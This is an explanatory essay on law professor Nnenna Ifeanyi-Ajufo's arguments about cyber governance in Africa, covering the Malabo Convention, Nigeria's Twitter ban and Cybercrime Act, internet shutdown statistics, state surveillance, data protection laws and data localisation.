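# Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo on digital technology, AI and human rights in Africa

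## Who Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo is and which laws the arguments concern

Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo is a professor of law and technology at Leeds Beckett University in England who writes about how African states govern the internet. She mainly argues that African governments often cite cybersecurity to justify cutting their citizens' internet access or restricting what they do online, while leaving them poorly protected against crime and the misuse of their data.

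Ifeanyi-Ajufo gave a short version of the argument to The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, in July 2023. The subject was cyber governance, meaning the laws, institutions and international cooperation by which states manage security and conduct in cyberspace. Ifeanyi-Ajufo attributed the restrictions to habit, saying that African states are "accustomed to controlling activities in their territory" and have misunderstood a network without borders. The interview attributed the poor protection to a lack of skills, institutions and infrastructure. These explanations are quite different, because a government that lacks capacity needs training and money, while one that uses security as a pretext could use both against its critics.

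Ifeanyi-Ajufo became interested in technology through human rights work. In Leeds Beckett University's *Welcome to our new Professor of Law and Technology*, Ifeanyi-Ajufo traces the interest to a job in 2007 as a research assistant with the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups. Ifeanyi-Ajufo then took a master's degree in information technology law, with a thesis on access to technology and human rights, and later taught law at Baze University in Abuja, Lancaster University Ghana and several British universities before joining Leeds Beckett in 2023. A non-residential fellowship at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, from 2022 to 2024, led to a paper on race and dependence on technology.

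Besides teaching, Ifeanyi-Ajufo works in policy. Ifeanyi-Ajufo has been vice-chair of the African Union Cyber Security Experts Group since 2019, and has advised the Union's Commission and its member states on cybersecurity law. Ifeanyi-Ajufo is also an associate fellow at Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute. Its profile, *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*, lists work as an African Union delegate to two sets of United Nations talks, on a cybercrime treaty and on the security of digital technology, and a role advising the Union's advisory group on AI.

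Ifeanyi-Ajufo criticises African governments and also advises the African Union, which those governments formed. The post does not seem to have softened the criticism much. Asked in the 2023 interview how African governments were doing on cyber governance, Ifeanyi-Ajufo answered "Not very well", and went on to fault the Union itself for its absence from UN discussions. If the post has influenced anything, it is more likely the proposed remedies, which rely heavily on the Union's own treaty and on cooperation between the criticised governments, whereas an outsider might have started with courts, journalists or opposition parties.

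### The 2013 argument: access as a human right

In the earliest published work, *Human Rights and Access to Information and Communication Technologies*, Ifeanyi-Ajufo (2013) asked whether phones, computers and the internet have become so necessary that access to them is a human right, or at least follows from one. A 132-page book of the same year has the same question in its title.

The UN General Assembly declared in 1986 that every person is entitled to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. Ifeanyi-Ajufo argues that nobody can take much part in the modern economy without these technologies, comparing their role to that of electricity in the industrial age. Access is therefore a "derivative" of the right to development. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on sharing in scientific advancement and its benefits, gives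 further support. On this account, the only reason no treaty lists access alongside education and housing is that the drafters could not have foreseen the technology.

Lawyers have long objected that the right to development is too vague for a court to apply. Ifeanyi-Ajufo replies that courts apply vague notions such as good faith all the time, and that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has found Nigeria in violation of the rights to health and to a clean environment. This reply works for social rights that a treaty spells out, but it is weaker for a right that has to be derived from another right. The derivation may also create more rights than intended. Ifeanyi-Ajufo notes that the technologies need electricity and that most developing countries barely have a constant supply. By the same reasoning, electricity is a human right too, and perhaps roads and banking. Some readers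 will accept that, while others will conclude that something can be necessary for a right without being a right itself.

The practical recommendation does not depend on settling this. Ifeanyi-Ajufo wanted governments to take a human rights-based approach to the digital divide, the gap between people who have these technologies and the skills to use them and people who do not. This means first identifying who holds the right and who owes the duty, then checking whether the duty-holders are meeting their obligations, without discrimination and with the people concerned taking part in the decisions. For national policy, it meant, among other things, making telecoms companies spend part of their revenue on people without access, teaching digital skills at every level of school, and sometimes providing free access. Ifeanyi-Ajufo gave the examples of a mother in a village in Abia State, Nigeria,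 who should be able to phone the nearest hospital, and a roadside mechanic who should be able to call around for a spare part before crossing town.

Ifeanyi-Ajufo treats governments here mostly as providers that have done too little, and even lists national security and crime prevention among the good uses that states make of technology. The later work also describes states taking access away. The 2013 scheme of right-holders and duty-holders fits such cases rather well, because it is easier to show that a government switched off a network than that it was too slow to build one.

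Whether internet access is a human right is still an open legal question. Lawal, Ola and Chuma-Okoro (2025) found in *Towards the recognition of internet access as a human right in Nigeria* that many countries, including Nigeria, do not formally recognise it as one. They saw growing support for treating access as integral to other rights, but their example was freedom of expression, not development.

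### The treaties and norms

Most of the later arguments concern international rules, several of which come from the African Union. The Union is the organisation of Africa's 55 states and succeeded the Organisation of African Unity, founded in 1963. Its Commission, which acts as a secretariat, is in Addis Ababa. A convention adopted by the Union binds only the states that formally consent to it by ratifying or acceding to it, and a signature alone is not enough.

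Regional communities of neighbouring states also make their own rules. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has a directive on fighting cybercrime, which requires its members to achieve a result but lets them choose how. It also has a court that hears human rights cases. The Southern African Development Community has a model law on cybercrime, a template that its members don't have to adopt.

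The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is the oldest of the relevant treaties. African states adopted it in June 1981 and it entered into force in October 1986, according to the African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*. A party must recognise the rights in the Charter and pass laws or take other measures to give effect to them. These rights include the right to receive information and to express opinions within the law, the right to a fair hearing, and the right to development, which the 2013 article relied on. The Charter has no article on privacy. Parties report every two years to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which also hears complaints. Nigeria ratified in 1983, Egypt in 1984 and Algeria in 1987, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Ratifying countries*. All three were still outside the Union's cybersecurity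 treaty in late 2025, so their duties to citizens online rest on the Charter.

That newer text is the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, or Malabo Convention, after the capital of Equatorial Guinea where the Union adopted it on 27 June 2014. Officials had drafted it in 2011, as Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) points out, so the text is older than its date suggests. It puts three subjects into one treaty:

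- On electronic transactions, a party must have rules for online trade, contracts and signatures.
- On personal data, it must pass a data protection law and set up an authority to supervise those who collect and store data.
- On cybersecurity and cybercrime, it must adopt a national policy, make certain acts criminal offences and cooperate with other states' investigators. A clause in this part tells parties to respect the African Charter and basic rights while doing so.

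The convention needed 15 ratifications, which took nine years to collect. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, and the treaty took effect 30 days later, on 8 June, as Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023) had predicted.

The current number of states that have ratified the Malabo Convention is uncertain. The latest official list that names them, dated 8 July 2024, has 16 ratifications and 21 signatures (African Union, 2024). São Tomé and Príncipe was the sixteenth state to ratify. Thirteen states had signed without ratifying, including Nigeria and South Africa, and 26 had done neither, including Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gave 16 at the end of October 2025. A campaign page, the Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention*, gives 20 "as of 2026" but does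 not list the ratifying states. Four more states may have ratified since October 2025, but 16 of 55 is the safer figure until a list with names confirms the increase. Even 20 would be little more than a third.

Kenya's cabinet approved the Malabo Convention in 2025, but the treaty was still awaiting approval by the National Assembly in September 2026 (Naliaka, 2026, *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*).

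African states can also join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty of 2001. Paradigm Initiative's *Assesing The United Nations Cybertreaty Process* (2022) describes its purpose as bringing national laws into line, improving methods of investigation and fostering cooperation. A party must criminalise acts such as breaking into computers and computer fraud, give its police legal powers to preserve and obtain electronic evidence, and help other parties gather theirs. The convention does not regulate electronic trade or set up data protection authorities, so it covers roughly one of Malabo's three subjects. Chatham House counted 13 African parties in October 2025. Ghana has ratified both treaties, and in 2023 Ifeanyi-Ajufo called it one of the continent's good stories.

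The UN norms of responsible state behaviour are eleven voluntary norms from 2015 about what states should and should not do with digital technology. Under them, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts online, should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, and should respect human rights on the internet. States do not ratify the norms and are not legally bound by them, although some of the norms repeat duties that states already have under treaties.

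Another treaty is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Ifeanyi-Ajufo helped negotiate for the African Union. The talks, chaired by Algeria, originated in a General Assembly resolution of December 2019, and states began signing the convention in Hanoi in October 2025.

### The main texts

The writings are scattered over journals, policy sites and speeches, and they differ in how much argument they contain. The ones that matter most here, apart from the 2013 article and the interview with The Conversation, are these:

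- *Net Politics in Africa* (January 2022), a blog post for the European Union Institute for Security Studies. It concerns "net nationalism", Ifeanyi-Ajufo's term for state attempts to nationalise the internet and align citizens' online activity with the government's interest.
- *Cyber governance in Africa* (May 2023), an article in the journal *Policy Design and Practice* and the main scholarly treatment. It came out 20 days before the Malabo Convention took effect.
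- EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force* (September 2023), a blog post by Ifeanyi-Ajufo on what the first 15 parties now had to do.
- *Technology Dependence and Racial Inequality* (October 2023), the Harvard discussion paper, on building human rights into technology at the design stage.
- *Africa and the UN Cybercrime Convention Process* (April 2024), slides for a workshop on cyber diplomacy.
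- A briefing to the UN Security Council (June 2024), for a debate on peace and security in cyberspace.
- The University of Oxford's *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo* (undated), an interview about "cyber-militarisation", or treating cybersecurity as a matter of national security and not of citizens' vulnerability.

Very little of this work is about AI in particular. Leeds Beckett University's *Professor Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo* lists 19 publications, and only one has a title that mentions AI, a co-written 2024 chapter on AI and cyber espionage. That chapter is about spying and international security, not how African governments treat their own citizens. Elsewhere, Ifeanyi-Ajufo usually refers to "digital technologies" and "cyberspace". Much of what Ifeanyi-Ajufo says about them may well apply to AI, but in most cases readers have to argue for that themselves.

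## How cybersecurity becomes a reason to cut access, watch citizens and punish speech

In *Net Politics in Africa* (EU Cyber Direct, 2021), Ifeanyi-Ajufo argues that many governments, used to controlling their territory, try to bring a borderless network back under national control. They treat online political dissent as a threat to the state and respond with bans, shutdowns and broad criminal laws, which they call cybersecurity.

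Ifeanyi-Ajufo calls this net nationalism. The term covers both national control of the internet, often through indiscriminate laws, and pressure on citizens to behave online as the government would like. A government could do the first without the second, for example by requiring foreign companies to register locally without caring much what its citizens write. Using one term for both makes it a little too easy to move from criticizing regulation to criticizing repression.

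By 2023 Ifeanyi-Ajufo was placing more emphasis on digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control the networks, data and online activity in its territory. Governments present internet shutdowns as a way to regain that control, but UN experts regard blanket shutdowns as violations of human rights law. Ifeanyi-Ajufo concluded that the UN norms of responsible state behaviour were largely theoretical in Africa.

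In *The current state of cybersecurity in Africa*, an interview by Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, Ifeanyi-Ajufo links cyber-militarisation to a trend of "cyber-authoritarianism" and attributes part of the trend to Russian and Chinese influence. A cybersecurity policy can be militarised without involving soldiers if it mostly protects the government, rather than protecting citizens from fraud and data theft. Ifeanyi-Ajufo contrasts this with the African Union's digital strategy for 2020 to 2030, which calls for a people-centred approach.

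Ifeanyi-Ajufo also argues that net nationalism damages cybersecurity itself. Police need evidence from other countries, and African institutions with few skills and little money need this help more than most. Foreign investigators might plausibly hesitate to help a government that prosecutes its critics, but *Net Politics in Africa* gives no case in which a shutdown or ban led another country to withhold help, so this part of the argument remains a prediction.

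### Nigeria's Twitter ban

Ifeanyi-Ajufo's main example is Nigeria's ban on Twitter, which lasted from June 2021 to January 2022. After many Nigerians complained, Twitter had deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened secessionists. Two days later the government suspended the platform, citing activities "capable of undermining Nigeria's corporate existence". It accused Twitter of supporting secessionists and threatened to prosecute anyone who kept using it. According to the EU Cyber Direct post, officials then said Twitter should register in Nigeria, hinted that other platforms might have to as well, and urged lawmakers to give the government full power to regulate online media.

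Nobody had broken into a network or stolen any data, so this had little to do with cybersecurity in the ordinary sense. The government's stated worry about separatism was not absurd, since Nigeria fought a civil war over secession from 1967 to 1970. But it blocked the whole platform for everyone just after the company had overruled the president, and the timing looks more like retaliation than a considered response to that worry.

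In June 2021 the ECOWAS Court ordered Nigeria not to prosecute people for using Twitter while the case was pending, and in July 2022 it ruled that the ban had violated freedom of expression. The Conversation's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2025), an interview with the editors of a book on the subject, credits Nigerian litigants with a ruling that forced the government to lift its ban. If this refers to the Twitter ban, the dates don't support it, because the final judgment came six months after the ban ended. The lawsuits may have added some pressure, but the government said it lifted the ban because Twitter had agreed to set up a Nigerian legal entity and pay tax there.

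### Section 24 of the Cybercrime Act

A ban is temporary, whereas a criminal law stays available to every later government. A Commonwealth report of 2024 on cybercrime laws names three principles for judging laws of this kind:

- Legality: a restriction needs a basis in law, and the law must be clear enough for people to know in advance what it forbids.
- Necessity: the restriction must serve a legitimate aim that a milder measure would not achieve.
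- Proportionality: the harm to rights must not outweigh the benefit.

The Twitter ban fails on all three, most obviously on legality, since no Nigerian statute made it a crime to open Twitter.

Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrime Act 2015 made it a crime to send a message by computer that was "grossly offensive" or indecent, or one that the sender knew to be false and sent to cause, among other things, "annoyance", "inconvenience", "insult" or "needless anxiety". The maximum penalty was three years in prison, a fine of seven million naira, or both. A Nigerian campaign group challenged the section before the ECOWAS Court, arguing that it was too vague. In July 2020 the Court held that it violated the right to free expression in the African Charter and in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and told Nigeria to repeal or amend it, an order the Court had to repeat in 2022.

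The section failed partly because it does not give fair warning, since a journalist can't know in advance which article an official will find grossly offensive. Preventing annoyance is also hardly a reason to limit speech, let alone one that justifies three years in prison.

Nigeria amended section 24 in February 2024. The offensive-message offence now covers only pornography, and a false message is criminal only if the sender knows it is false and means to cause "a breakdown of law and order" or a threat to life. This is an improvement, but prosecutors still have wide discretion, because almost any harsh criticism of a government could in theory lead to disorder. In May 2024 police held the journalist Daniel Ojukwu for more than a week under the Act after an article about alleged misuse of public money. In September 2025 the state security service charged the activist and former presidential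 candidate Omoyele Sowore under the amended section for calling President Bola Tinubu a criminal online. Even without a conviction, detention and a trial can deter other critics.

These cases support Ifeanyi-Ajufo's remark that African court decisions "have not served as deterrents", though the remark is too sweeping. Courts seem better at ending a shutdown than at preventing later ones. Zimbabwe's High Court ended a six-day blackout in 2019, and Sudanese litigants have twice won orders to restore the internet, according to Context's *Africa's internet shutdowns double in less than a decade*.

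In July 2026 Mozambique's Constitutional Council ruled that a government needs lawful authority to order an internet shutdown before it can try to justify one, according to *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026) by the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a research group. The ruling is useful where no such authority exists, but a parliament can create it. Kenya and Zambia both passed laws in 2025 that widened government powers over online content, data and networks. In allAfrica's *Offline and Silenced*, two analysts at the Institute for Security Studies argue that such laws create a quieter and more permanent form of control than shutdowns. A determined government can therefore pass the test of legality more easily than those of necessity and proportionality, which matter more once it has the legal authority.

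### How often governments cut access

Ifeanyi-Ajufo cites 12 internet shutdowns in Africa in 2017, 20 in 2018 and 25 in 2019. The figures appear to come from Access Now, a digital rights group that runs the #KeepItOn campaign against shutdowns, but the counts for 2017 and 2018 vary between sources. The Associated Press (2019) reported the group's counts for those years as 13 and 21. BusinessLIVE's *Which African nations were responsible for 2019's worst internet outages?* (2020) gives a rise of eight between 2018 and 2019, which implies 17 for 2018.

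Access Now broadly counts decisions to disrupt access rather than individual outages. Under its *KeepItOn data methodology*, a disruption counts only if it lasts more than an hour and the group can attribute it to someone. A planned series of cuts during one exam season counts as one shutdown, but several snap decisions during a month of protests count as several. A block on a platform such as Facebook counts once for each year it lasts, while a block on a news site does not count. The group also adds old cases when it learns of them, and its worldwide total for 2024 has already risen from 296 to 304.

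The count of 193 shutdowns in 41 African countries from 2016 to 2024, which accompanied Anthonio and Roberts's *Internet Shutdowns in Africa* (2025), comes from the same data. Ethiopia had at least 30, Sudan 21, Algeria 14 and Chad 10, so four countries account for nearly two fifths of the total. These figures support Ifeanyi-Ajufo's point that African governments differ in their views of cybersecurity, although the 41 countries make up most of the continent.

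Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) lists 30 internet shutdowns in 15 African countries in 2025. It leaves out Sudan, Algeria and Libya, which had five more between them according to the global country figures in Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026). That makes 35, but the African entries in the global figures add up to 36, probably because a shutdown in Cameroon that also disrupted the Central African Republic is counted under both countries. ADF's *Internet Shutdowns Spread in Africa* (2026) also gives a total of 36, but attributes the shutdowns to 15 countries instead of 18.

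The difference in coverage also explains why The Guardian's *Internet Shutdowns at Record High in Africa as Access 'Weaponised'* (2025) called 21 shutdowns in 2024 a record, even though Access Now had counted 25 for 2019. Six of those 25 were in Algeria, and the newer series apparently leaves out North Africa.

| Year | Shutdowns | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14 | Whole continent |
| 2019 | 25 | Whole continent |
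| 2024 | 21 | Apparently without Sudan and North Africa |
| 2024 | 28 | Whole continent |
| 2025 | 30 | Without Sudan, Algeria and Libya |
| 2025 | 35 or 36 | Whole continent |

Shutdowns have become more common since Ifeanyi-Ajufo wrote, on either definition of Africa. Better record-keeping probably accounts for some of the increase, because Access Now says it used to miss many platform blocks. Africa is not unusual by world standards. Rosson and Anthonio counted 313 shutdowns worldwide in 2025, including 95 in Myanmar and 65 in India.

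*Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), by Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre, gives a different picture of the causes. It lists 59 exam-related shutdowns worldwide in 2025, compared with 11 in Access Now's data, presumably because it counts shutdowns in the same exam season separately. Protest-related shutdowns in its data fell from 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024. Both counts are poor measures of severity. About 71% of the shutdowns in the Internet Society's data ended within a day, while the one in Ethiopia's Tigray region lasted about 819 days, during a civil war.

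Tanzania had the most shutdowns in Africa in 2025, with eight. On 29 October, election day, the authorities shut down the internet nationwide for five days while security forces attacked protesters. Rosson and Anthonio describe how people recorded the violence, sent the material out in small batches and published more when the connection returned. The authorities had also restricted access during the 2020 election, an example Ifeanyi-Ajufo used in 2021.

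No full count for 2026 exists yet, but the practice has continued. Uganda cut internet access and blocked social media around its January election. allAfrica's *Couper les réseaux sociaux pour éteindre les crises* (2026) reports that Gabon restored several social networks on 24 October after more than eight months.

### Watching citizens

Ifeanyi-Ajufo has said little about governments watching their own citizens. The closest example in the Oxford interview is a mention of reports that servers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters were secretly sending data to China, but that is foreign spying on an institution. The idea of cyber-militarisation extends naturally to domestic surveillance, but readers have to make that connection themselves.

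CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025) covers 14 countries, drawing on local researchers, published literature and interviews. It reports that state and private bodies are deploying facial recognition cameras, phone spyware and biometric identity systems with weak legal safeguards and little judicial oversight. In Rwanda, Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over a phone, was used against journalists and dissidents. At least nine African countries, including Kenya, Uganda and Zambia, have "smart city" surveillance systems, and there are reports that Uganda planned to monitor social media with AI before the 2026 election. Zimbabwe agreed to give two Chinese companies biometric data for training facial recognition systems.

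CIPESA also cites interview research from Uganda and Zimbabwe, which found that people who thought the state was watching censored themselves, avoided people and organisations they believed to be under surveillance, and trusted others less. This made it harder to organise politically. These effects can occur even if the cameras work poorly. Someone who has stopped attending meetings may never learn whether anyone was watching, whereas a shutdown is visible to everyone it affects and eventually ends.

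The evidence is weaker on how widespread these practices are, because CIPESA's study is qualitative and a list of countries that have bought cameras does not show how often police use them against critics rather than thieves. But it is fairly clear, from other work too, that the practices are increasing. Paradigm Initiative's review of 29 African countries found that many governments increased shutdowns, surveillance and arrests in 2025, while a few passed better laws to protect users' data, according to Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026).

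### Misunderstanding or suppression

Ifeanyi-Ajufo gives two explanations for the restrictions and does not really choose between them. *Net Politics in Africa* describes governments as "obviously misunderstanding what cybersecurity entails", but the same passage says they look for ways to quash dissent "under the guise of" national security, which implies intent. Training and better model laws might correct a misunderstanding, but stopping deliberate suppression requires courts, and perhaps telecoms companies that refuse the government's orders.

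Misunderstanding is the most plausible explanation where the problem is how a law was drafted. The original section 24 closely resembles section 127 of Britain's Communications Act 2003, which also refers to "grossly offensive" messages and "needless anxiety". Ifeanyi-Ajufo has complained that African lawmakers copy Western laws without considering local conditions, and section 24 looks like an example. Such wording can do far more damage where the police answer to the politicians a message annoyed than where prosecutors are cautious. Exam shutdowns may also be a sincere mistake, since officials do want to stop cheating, but shutdowns are a very crude way to do it.

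Most of the other evidence points to suppression. Shutdowns in Africa cluster around political events: in 2025 Access Now linked 14 to protests and political instability and eight to elections. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of protest-related shutdowns worldwide, excluding India, where the law requires publication. An official who believed a blackout protected the public would have little reason to hide it. The finding also counts against Ifeanyi-Ajufo's claim that governments "always" present these moves as security measures, because they often say nothing.

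Greater technical competence does not seem to do much to prevent these abuses either. In the Oxford interview, Ifeanyi-Ajufo praised Tanzania for notable progress on cybersecurity infrastructure and Togo for advances that included a plan for a regional cybersecurity centre. Togo had also hosted the first summit of African heads of state on cybersecurity. Tanzania later imposed the five-day election blackout. Togo responded to protests in June 2025 by blocking Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube, and from July to early September it slowed the internet every day from 9 am until midnight. Such restrictions require some technical control, and it is hard to believe that Togo's officials did not understand the purpose of the summit they had hosted.

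Both explanations can be true. A president who has governed for decades may honestly see no difference between a threat to the government and a threat to the country. But teaching that president about cybersecurity would probably not change their mind, so it makes sense to treat the case as suppression when choosing remedies.

### Power over foreign platforms

Gagliardone and Stremlau (2022) offer a rival account in *It's Time to Revisit the Framing of Internet Shutdowns in Africa*. They argue that some shutdowns are also "forms of contestation" against foreign companies that greatly influence African politics and take little responsibility for it, though they do not defend shutdowns. They note that in 2020, 87% of the time spent training algorithms to detect disinformation went on English content, although only 9% of users were English speakers. Facebook complied with Germany's demands to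 remove illegal content but largely dismissed requests from African leaders.

Their main case is Uganda's election of January 2021. The communications regulator asked Google to remove 17 YouTube accounts that it accused of inciting violence, and Google refused because there was no court order. Facebook then took down several pro-government pages for coordinated deception, on the advice of an outside research group, despite allegations that the opposition used similar tactics. President Yoweri Museveni accused Facebook of arrogance. The government shut down the internet for the election and was still blocking Facebook in 2025.

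This account also gives more weight to violence than Ifeanyi-Ajufo does. A later article, *Internet Shutdowns, Sovereignty, and the Postcolonial State in Africa* (2024), applies similar reasoning to armed conflict and argues that some governments use shutdowns to reassert sovereignty where borders and national identity are in dispute. During the Tigray war, according to CIPESA, platforms failed to catch genocidal posts in local languages, partly because Facebook had too few moderators who could read them. A government that fears massacres and can't get a response from a platform has a motive for a shutdown other than "quashing dissent".

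Gagliardone and Stremlau explain blocks on a single platform better. Nigeria banned Twitter after the company removed a president's post, and lifted the ban after the company agreed to register and pay tax, which looks a lot like a negotiation. If so, governments might block platforms less often if companies moderated African languages properly and had a fair procedure for official requests. In *Net Politics in Africa*, Ifeanyi-Ajufo's remedies for shutdowns are mostly treaties and cooperation between states, which do not deal with governments' grievances with the companies.

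Their account does much less to explain a nationwide blackout on election day, which cuts off hospitals, banks and text messages as well as Facebook. Nor does it explain why Togo blocked Signal, a private messaging service with no public feed to moderate. Even in Tigray, fear of hate speech can't easily justify cutting people off for more than two years when they needed a connection to reach medical care and emergency aid. And when Nigeria charges someone over a post, or threatens to prosecute ordinary Twitter users, the target is a Nigerian, not a Californian company. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's account explains these cases better, at least without the word "misunderstanding".

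## Weak data protection, imported technology and AI

Ifeanyi-Ajufo also complains that African states do little to protect their citizens' data, a problem in which foreign companies are again central. Much of that data passes through equipment designed outside Africa and ends up on servers abroad. Even a government that passes a good law can have little power over the company handling the data.

### Copied laws and weak regulators

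In the interview with Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, Ifeanyi-Ajufo says that many African states lack robust data protection laws and often copy foreign ones "without the capacity for effective implementation". The usual model is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It gives people rights over their data and lets regulators fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. Ifeanyi-Ajufo recalls picking up an African country's data protection bill in 2018 that was a word-for-word copy of the UK Data Protection Act.

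The interview doesn't identify the country or the UK Act, so the story is hard to check. If it was the 2018 Act, the copy would have been very odd, because much of that Act only fills in details of the GDPR and makes little sense without it.

Copying a foreign law gives a country wording that courts elsewhere have already tested, and it can help with the EU, which lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. But the country doesn't also get the regulator, lawyers and technicians that make the original law work. A dissertation by Odubela (April 2026), for which Leeds Beckett University lists Ifeanyi-Ajufo as an editor, argues that many African states have adopted rules that look internationally compliant but do not fit the African Union's aims. The dissertation develops Ifeanyi-Ajufo's view but is hardly independent support for it.

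By 2025 about 40 of the African Union's 55 states had a data protection law, compared with fewer than 20 a decade earlier. Counts differ by a few, partly because some include laws that have not taken effect. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's point about implementation therefore now applies more widely than the point about missing legislation. The number of states with a working data protection authority is harder to establish, since some authorities exist only in law. Seychelles passed a Data Protection Act in 2003, never brought it into force, and replaced it twenty years later. Lesotho passed one in the early 2010s and a decade later still had no commission to enforce it.

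Nigeria has a data protection law and an active regulator, with mixed results. In June 2024, a year after the Nigeria Data Protection Act took effect, the campaign group Paradigm Initiative reported that a website was selling Nigerians' national identity numbers and other personal details for 100 naira each, about seven US cents. The state identity agency denied that anyone had breached its database.

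A month later Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, $220 million after a 38-month investigation. The commission found, among other things, that Meta had shared Nigerians' data without proper consent and had given them less control over it than it gave users in countries with similar rules. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The commission relied partly on a 2019 Nigerian data regulation that borrowed heavily from the GDPR, so copied rules did some good in this case.

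Kenya is another counterexample. Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their irises, signed up hundreds of thousands of Kenyans before the government suspended it in 2023. In May 2025, almost two years after the suspension, the High Court ruled in a case brought by campaign groups that Worldcoin had not properly assessed the risks or obtained valid consent, and ordered it to delete the Kenyans' biometric data.

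These laws do give some protection, but they seem to work better against rich foreign companies than against the state, as one would expect from governments that put their own security first. South Africa's regulator, however, fined the country's justice department five million rand in 2023 over poor data security.

AI raises a further problem, because a system can treat someone unfairly without leaking or misusing their data. The Nigerian Act gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The commentator Godwin Agaba Ochube therefore somewhat overstates the gap in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) when he argues that the Act governs what happens to data, "not what complex AI systems do with it", and that profiling and automated bias mostly fall outside it. But a bank can probably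 avoid the rule on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the credit-scoring software recommends, and a rejected applicant has no easy way to discover that the software works worse for people like them.

### Data centres and data colonialism

Ifeanyi-Ajufo describes the building of data centres in Africa as a phase of "data capitalism" and says that it could amount to data colonialism, in which foreign companies or states extract a region's data mainly for their own benefit. If a foreign company pays for a data centre, the host country gets a building, some jobs and faster connections, but the company may keep the skills, the profits and the control. Ifeanyi-Ajufo worries that African leaders readily hand comprehensive national data to companies such as Google without thinking much about what they are giving away.

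Asked about China's programme of digital investment abroad, Ifeanyi-Ajufo said that American and European aid also serves the donor's interests, and that Chinese products are popular in Africa because people can afford them. The important questions are how much local people take part in a project and whether they could later run it themselves.

The comparison with colonialism is weak because data, unlike exported copper, can be copied. Ghana does not lose its health records when a company in California analyses them. It may lose privacy, bargaining power and a share of the company's earnings. These losses are real, but the remedies are contracts, taxes and privacy law, and keeping the data in the country would not by itself provide them. The comparison also largely leaves out consent. Many Africans use foreign services because they are good and free, and might reasonably object if a government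 blocked those services in the name of ending exploitation.

Others have applied the same reasoning to AI. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy Philip Thigo told a meeting in February 2026 that Africa should avoid AI systems that extract its data, concentrate the value elsewhere and create dependency. At another session, speakers from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, said that more than 1,000 African startups rely on foreign AI models (Digital Watch, *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*). This figure doesn't measure how dependent they are, because a startup that has downloaded a model can keep running it if its maker stops serving Africa, while one that rents access over the internet can suddenly lose its product.

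### Keeping data at home

A common response to these worries is data localisation, which requires companies or public bodies to store data inside the country. Senegal has been moving government data onto local servers with Chinese support. Wanyama reports in *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy* that Zimbabwe's plan for 2026 to 2030 also favours local data infrastructure over foreign storage.

Ifeanyi-Ajufo doubts that complete localisation is achievable, because most of the technology companies and infrastructure are foreign and many uses of data cross borders. Cybersecurity also requires cooperation with other states, which may give them access to the data. Another obstacle is that Africa has only 2% of the world's data centres, according to the Human Rights Research Center, which also warns that unreliable electricity could interrupt services such as AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

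Nigeria's dispute with Meta illustrates this. In a case separate from the consumer commission's, the country's data regulator wanted Meta to get approval before transferring any Nigerian's personal data abroad. Meta called the demand unrealistic and told a court that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. The two sides settled in October 2025. Nigeria was in a weak position to test whether Meta would leave, because its small businesses sell through Instagram.

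Ifeanyi-Ajufo does support localisation for government data, especially electoral data. Foreign companies often run African election systems and keep the data outside the continent. The case for an exception is fairly good. A voter register is small compared with a social network's traffic, the state already controls it, and few people abroad have a legitimate need for it. A foreign company or government that held it could leak it, alter it or withhold it when it is most needed.

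But voters also need protection from their own government. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the August 2017 presidential election partly because the electoral commission had not given the parties court-ordered access to its servers. The technology came from a French company, but the failure to comply was the Kenyan commission's own. Storing the data in Nairobi would have made the order easier to enforce, but the commission would have been no more willing to obey it. Localisation is also riskier where the government already watches its critics, since its police can access a local server more easily than one in Ireland. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's own account of how governments abuse digital sovereignty is a reason to have independent auditors and courts in place before data is localised.

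### The African Union headquarters

As an example of the gap between rhetoric and reality, Ifeanyi-Ajufo cites the reported transfer of data from the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa to China, dated to 2019 in the interview.

The date is wrong. The French newspaper *Le Monde* broke the story in January 2018, citing anonymous sources inside the Union. It reported that technicians had noticed unusually heavy network traffic every night between midnight and 2 am, when the offices were almost empty, and had found that the servers were copying their contents to Shanghai. The copying had allegedly gone on from the building's opening in 2012 until January 2017. The Union then bought its own servers. China's ambassador called the report absurd, and the chair of the African Union Commission said it was false.

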